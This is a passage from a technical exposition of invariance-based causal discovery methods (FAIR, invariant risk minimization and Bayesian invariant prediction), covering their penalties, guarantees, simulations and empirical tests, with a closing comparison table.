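where E_e is the average over environment e. To see what the opponents do, fix X_S = x. The mean residual in environment e is then D = m_e(x) − g(x), where m_e(x) is the mean of Y at x in that environment. The opponent maximises D·f − ½·f², which is largest at f = D, where it equals ½·D². With perfect opponents, the penalty is therefore

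(γ/2) · Σ_e E_e[ (m_e(X_S) − g(X_S))² ].

It is zero only if the same function g gives the mean of Y in every environment. It does not detect changes in only the variance or shape of the distribution.

The earlier example with slopes 2 and −1 shows the trade-off. If g uses X, its best prediction is 0.5·X, and the two opponents learn 1.5·X and −1.5·X. Leaving X out increases the squared error but removes the penalty. Ignoring the noise, the squared error and penalty add up to 4.5 + 2.25·γ with X and 5 without it, in units of the variance of X. Training therefore drops X when γ exceeds 0.22.

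The opponents must not use predictors that g doesn't use. In the drug study, the number of follow-up visits depends on blood pressure, so an opponent that used the number of visits could predict the residuals of a model that correctly uses only the dose. The penalty would then push g towards using all the predictors, as in ordinary regression.

### Which set it finds, and how fast

FAIR selects the stable set that predicts best, whereas invariant causal prediction reports only the predictors that all accepted sets share. The two methods therefore place different requirements on the environments. When the hospitals differ in dose but not in age, and doctors ignore age, the intersection omits age. FAIR includes it, because age improves the prediction and the mean remains stable. But in the first section's example of a false cause, FAIR would choose {X₁, X₂}, the invariant set that predicts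 better, although X₂ is an effect of Y.

The heterogeneity condition of Gu and colleagues excludes such cases. It requires that whenever adding a set of predictors to the true ones would change the pooled prediction, the mean of Y given that set differs between at least two environments, at predictor values that occur in both. In a causal graph without hidden variables or exact cancellations, the condition holds if the environments intervene on every direct effect of Y that is not also a consequence of another direct effect. FAIR then finds the parents of Y, possibly with some harmless predictors. If the environments don't intervene on some direct effects, FAIR also returns those effects and their other causes. Predictions from this larger set remain stable in a new environment if it intervenes only on variables that the old environments also changed.

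Under this condition, FAIR eventually learns the regression function as fast as a network that is given the right predictors from the start. The error shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is now the number of inputs to the hardest part of the function and β is the number of derivatives that part has. Suppose a function of five predictors is a sum of pieces that each have two derivatives and at most three inputs. Halving the error then takes about 11 times as much data, compared with 23 times if the function has no such structure.

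The weight γ must exceed a threshold that depends on how much bias each set causes and how unstable it is, which nobody knows in advance. Gu and colleagues used γ = 36 in their simulations. A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only the exact solution of the minimisation problem, which gradient training may not find. The hardness result makes it unlikely that any fast training method always finds it.

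### Selecting predictors by gradient descent

Each predictor is either in S or not, so there is no gradient to follow. Gu and colleagues solve this by multiplying each predictor by a gate between 0 and 1:

gate_j = 1 / (1 + exp((L − w_j)/τ)).

L is a random number redrawn at every step, and w_j is a parameter that the network learns. When the temperature τ is close to zero, the gate is almost always near 0 or 1, and it is open with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w_j)). Training starts with a higher τ so that the gates change smoothly, then gradually lowers it. Each step updates the opponents three times, then g and the gates once. After training, the researcher keeps the predictors whose gates are open with probability above, say, 90 percent, and fits an ordinary regression on them.

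FAIR was tested in simulations with linear effects on Y, only two environments, and 70 predictors, which form about 10²¹ candidate sets. The squared error of the coefficients stayed at about 1.5 for pooled regression, however large the sample, but was about 0.01 for FAIR with 1,000 data points per environment. With 5,000 per environment and a final refit, FAIR did almost as well as a regression on the true parents.

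Nonlinear simulations with 26 predictors gave similar results in large samples, but training was less smooth. The gates for some effects of Y at first opened as quickly as those for its parents, and closed only midway through training. Someone who stopped training early might therefore have reported effects as causes.

The most realistic test used a light tunnel, with an infrared sensor behind two polarising filters as the target. The target's five causes are the lamp's three colour settings and the angles of the two filters. The six other predictors were mostly readings from other sensors. The data came from two environments with 1,000 measurements each, and the second environment weakly disturbed the other sensors. Over 100 repetitions, FAIR with neural networks generally recovered the five causes. A linear version missed the two angles, because the transmitted light depends on the squared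 cosine of the angle between the filters. Selection by random forest importance missed four of the five causes and chose two sensors that are not causes.

Nonlinear invariant causal prediction selected no predictors. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the method being conservative and placing stronger requirements on the environments. But even with a perfect invariance test, it would have selected none in this experiment. The second environment disturbed only the other sensors, so the target had the same distribution in both environments and the empty set was invariant.

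They also checked predictions after strong interventions on each of the other sensors. A network trained on the five true causes explained about 91 percent of the variance every time, and FAIR with a refit did almost exactly as well. An ordinary network lost about 20 percentage points when the intervention affected the sensor it relied on most. But FAIR often selected the wrong predictors when it had only 200 measurements per environment.

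### Invariant risk minimization

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues had already proposed training a network for invariance in 2019. Their method, invariant risk minimization, was meant mainly for data such as images, where single pixels are not meaningful causes. The network learns a representation instead of selecting predictors. This representation is a transformation of all the inputs for which the same final prediction rule is best in every environment.

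Checking this directly is difficult, so the practical version uses a gradient penalty. Let Φ(X) be the network's prediction and R_e(w) the mean squared error in environment e after multiplying that prediction by w. If no rescaling would help, the derivative of R_e at w = 1 is zero. Training minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(1) + λ · R_e′(1)² ].

The derivative equals −2 times the average of (Y − Φ(X))·Φ(X). The penalty therefore checks only one number per environment, whereas FAIR's opponents can check any function of the selected predictors. For a linear model with three predictors and two environments, the penalty imposes two equations on three coefficients, which usually leaves a curve of solutions. The solution with the smallest error may well use effects of Y. Gu and colleagues note that even a linear model needs at least as many environments as predictors.

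In 2021, Pritish Kamath and colleagues showed that the gradient penalty may not capture the intended invariance, and Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that the method can fail when its assumptions do not hold. Patel adds that researchers often could not reproduce the method's advantage over ordinary training.

Gu and colleagues found similar results in their comparisons. In a linear simulation with 15 predictors, invariant risk minimization removed almost none of the bias of pooled regression, even though they chose its penalty weight using the true coefficients. They also trained linear classifiers to tell water birds from land birds, using 500 features that an existing network had extracted from photographs. Most birds appeared against the matching background in the training data, but almost none did in the test data. FAIR performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on photographs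 with random backgrounds. Invariant risk minimization performed worse than a lasso trained only on the environment where the backgrounds were less misleading.

### A probability for each set

Wu and colleagues take a Bayesian approach. They start with a prior probability for each candidate set and update it with the data. For each set S, they fit one model of Y to the pooled data, with density g, and one to each environment, with density p_e. The posterior probability of S is proportional to

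prior(S) · Π g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S),

where the product runs over all data points. If S is invariant, the pooled model fits as well as the separate ones and each ratio is close to 1. Otherwise, the product shrinks exponentially. If the logarithm of the ratio averages −0.05, then 200 data points reduce the probability of S by a factor of about 22,000. With an average of −0.005, the factor is only 2.7.

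Wu and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of the true set approaches 1 as the number of environments and the data in each of them grow, and approaches it faster when the environments differ more. The theorem assumes that only one set is invariant, but in the drug study both {dose} and {dose, eye colour} are. With linear models, equal prior probabilities and an eye colour equally common at both hospitals, the posterior probability of including eye colour is typically around 0.4, however large the sample. This problem doesn't arise in the simulations, because every variable that came before Y counted as part of the true set.

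Calculating the exact posterior still requires going through every set of predictors. The faster version, BIP-VI, gives each predictor its own probability of being in the set and adjusts these probabilities by gradient ascent. In the simulations with 450 predictors, it needed no screening and found the exact set almost every time once there were enough environments.

BIP-VI treats the predictors as independent, which is a poor approximation when one can replace another. Suppose the data show that either infant mortality or under-five mortality causes fertility, but not which. Giving each a probability of one half implies a 25 percent chance that neither does and a 25 percent chance that both do.

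On an updated version of the yeast data, BIP-VI considered all 6,169 possible causes of each gene. It made 371 correct predictions among those that Wu and colleagues could check against held-out deletions, compared with 67 for linear invariant causal prediction after screening. The share of correct predictions was also higher. But a deletion can change a gene's activity through other genes, so a correct prediction need not be a direct cause. All the experiments used linear models with normal noise, and it is still unknown how well the method works with flexible regressions.

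### Coverage, consistency or neither

A method is consistent if it finds the right answer as the amount of data grows without limit. Unlike coverage, consistency doesn't bound the errors at the actual sample size. In simulations with ten predictors, for example, linear invariant causal prediction rarely reported a false predictor, even with few environments, though it often reported nothing. The Bayesian methods needed fewer environments to find the exact set, but they made more false selections until there were many environments.

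| Method | Search | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset testing | all sets | p-value for each set, and coverage | valid test for the true parents |
| Subset testing after screening | sets of selected predictors | coverage, minus the risk of losing a parent | screening keeps all parents |
| Invariance-guided regularization | sets of up to k predictors | consistency, with error bounds | linear model, small invariant sets |
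| FAIR | gradient training | consistency, but only for the exact solution | environments reveal misleading predictors |
| Invariant risk minimization | gradient training | none in general | – |
| Bayesian model, exact | all sets | consistency | only one invariant set |
| Bayesian model, BIP-VI | gradient training | none yet | – |

The methods also differ when no set is invariant, for instance because the environments act directly on Y. With enough data, subset testing rejects every set, so the researcher learns that an assumption is wrong. The Bayesian posterior must add up to 1, so it concentrates on the least unstable set, and FAIR also returns some set of predictors. A researcher using either method can detect some of these failures by testing the learned set for invariance on new data, which takes only one test. A rejection indicates a problem with the set, but passing does not show that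 its members are causes.
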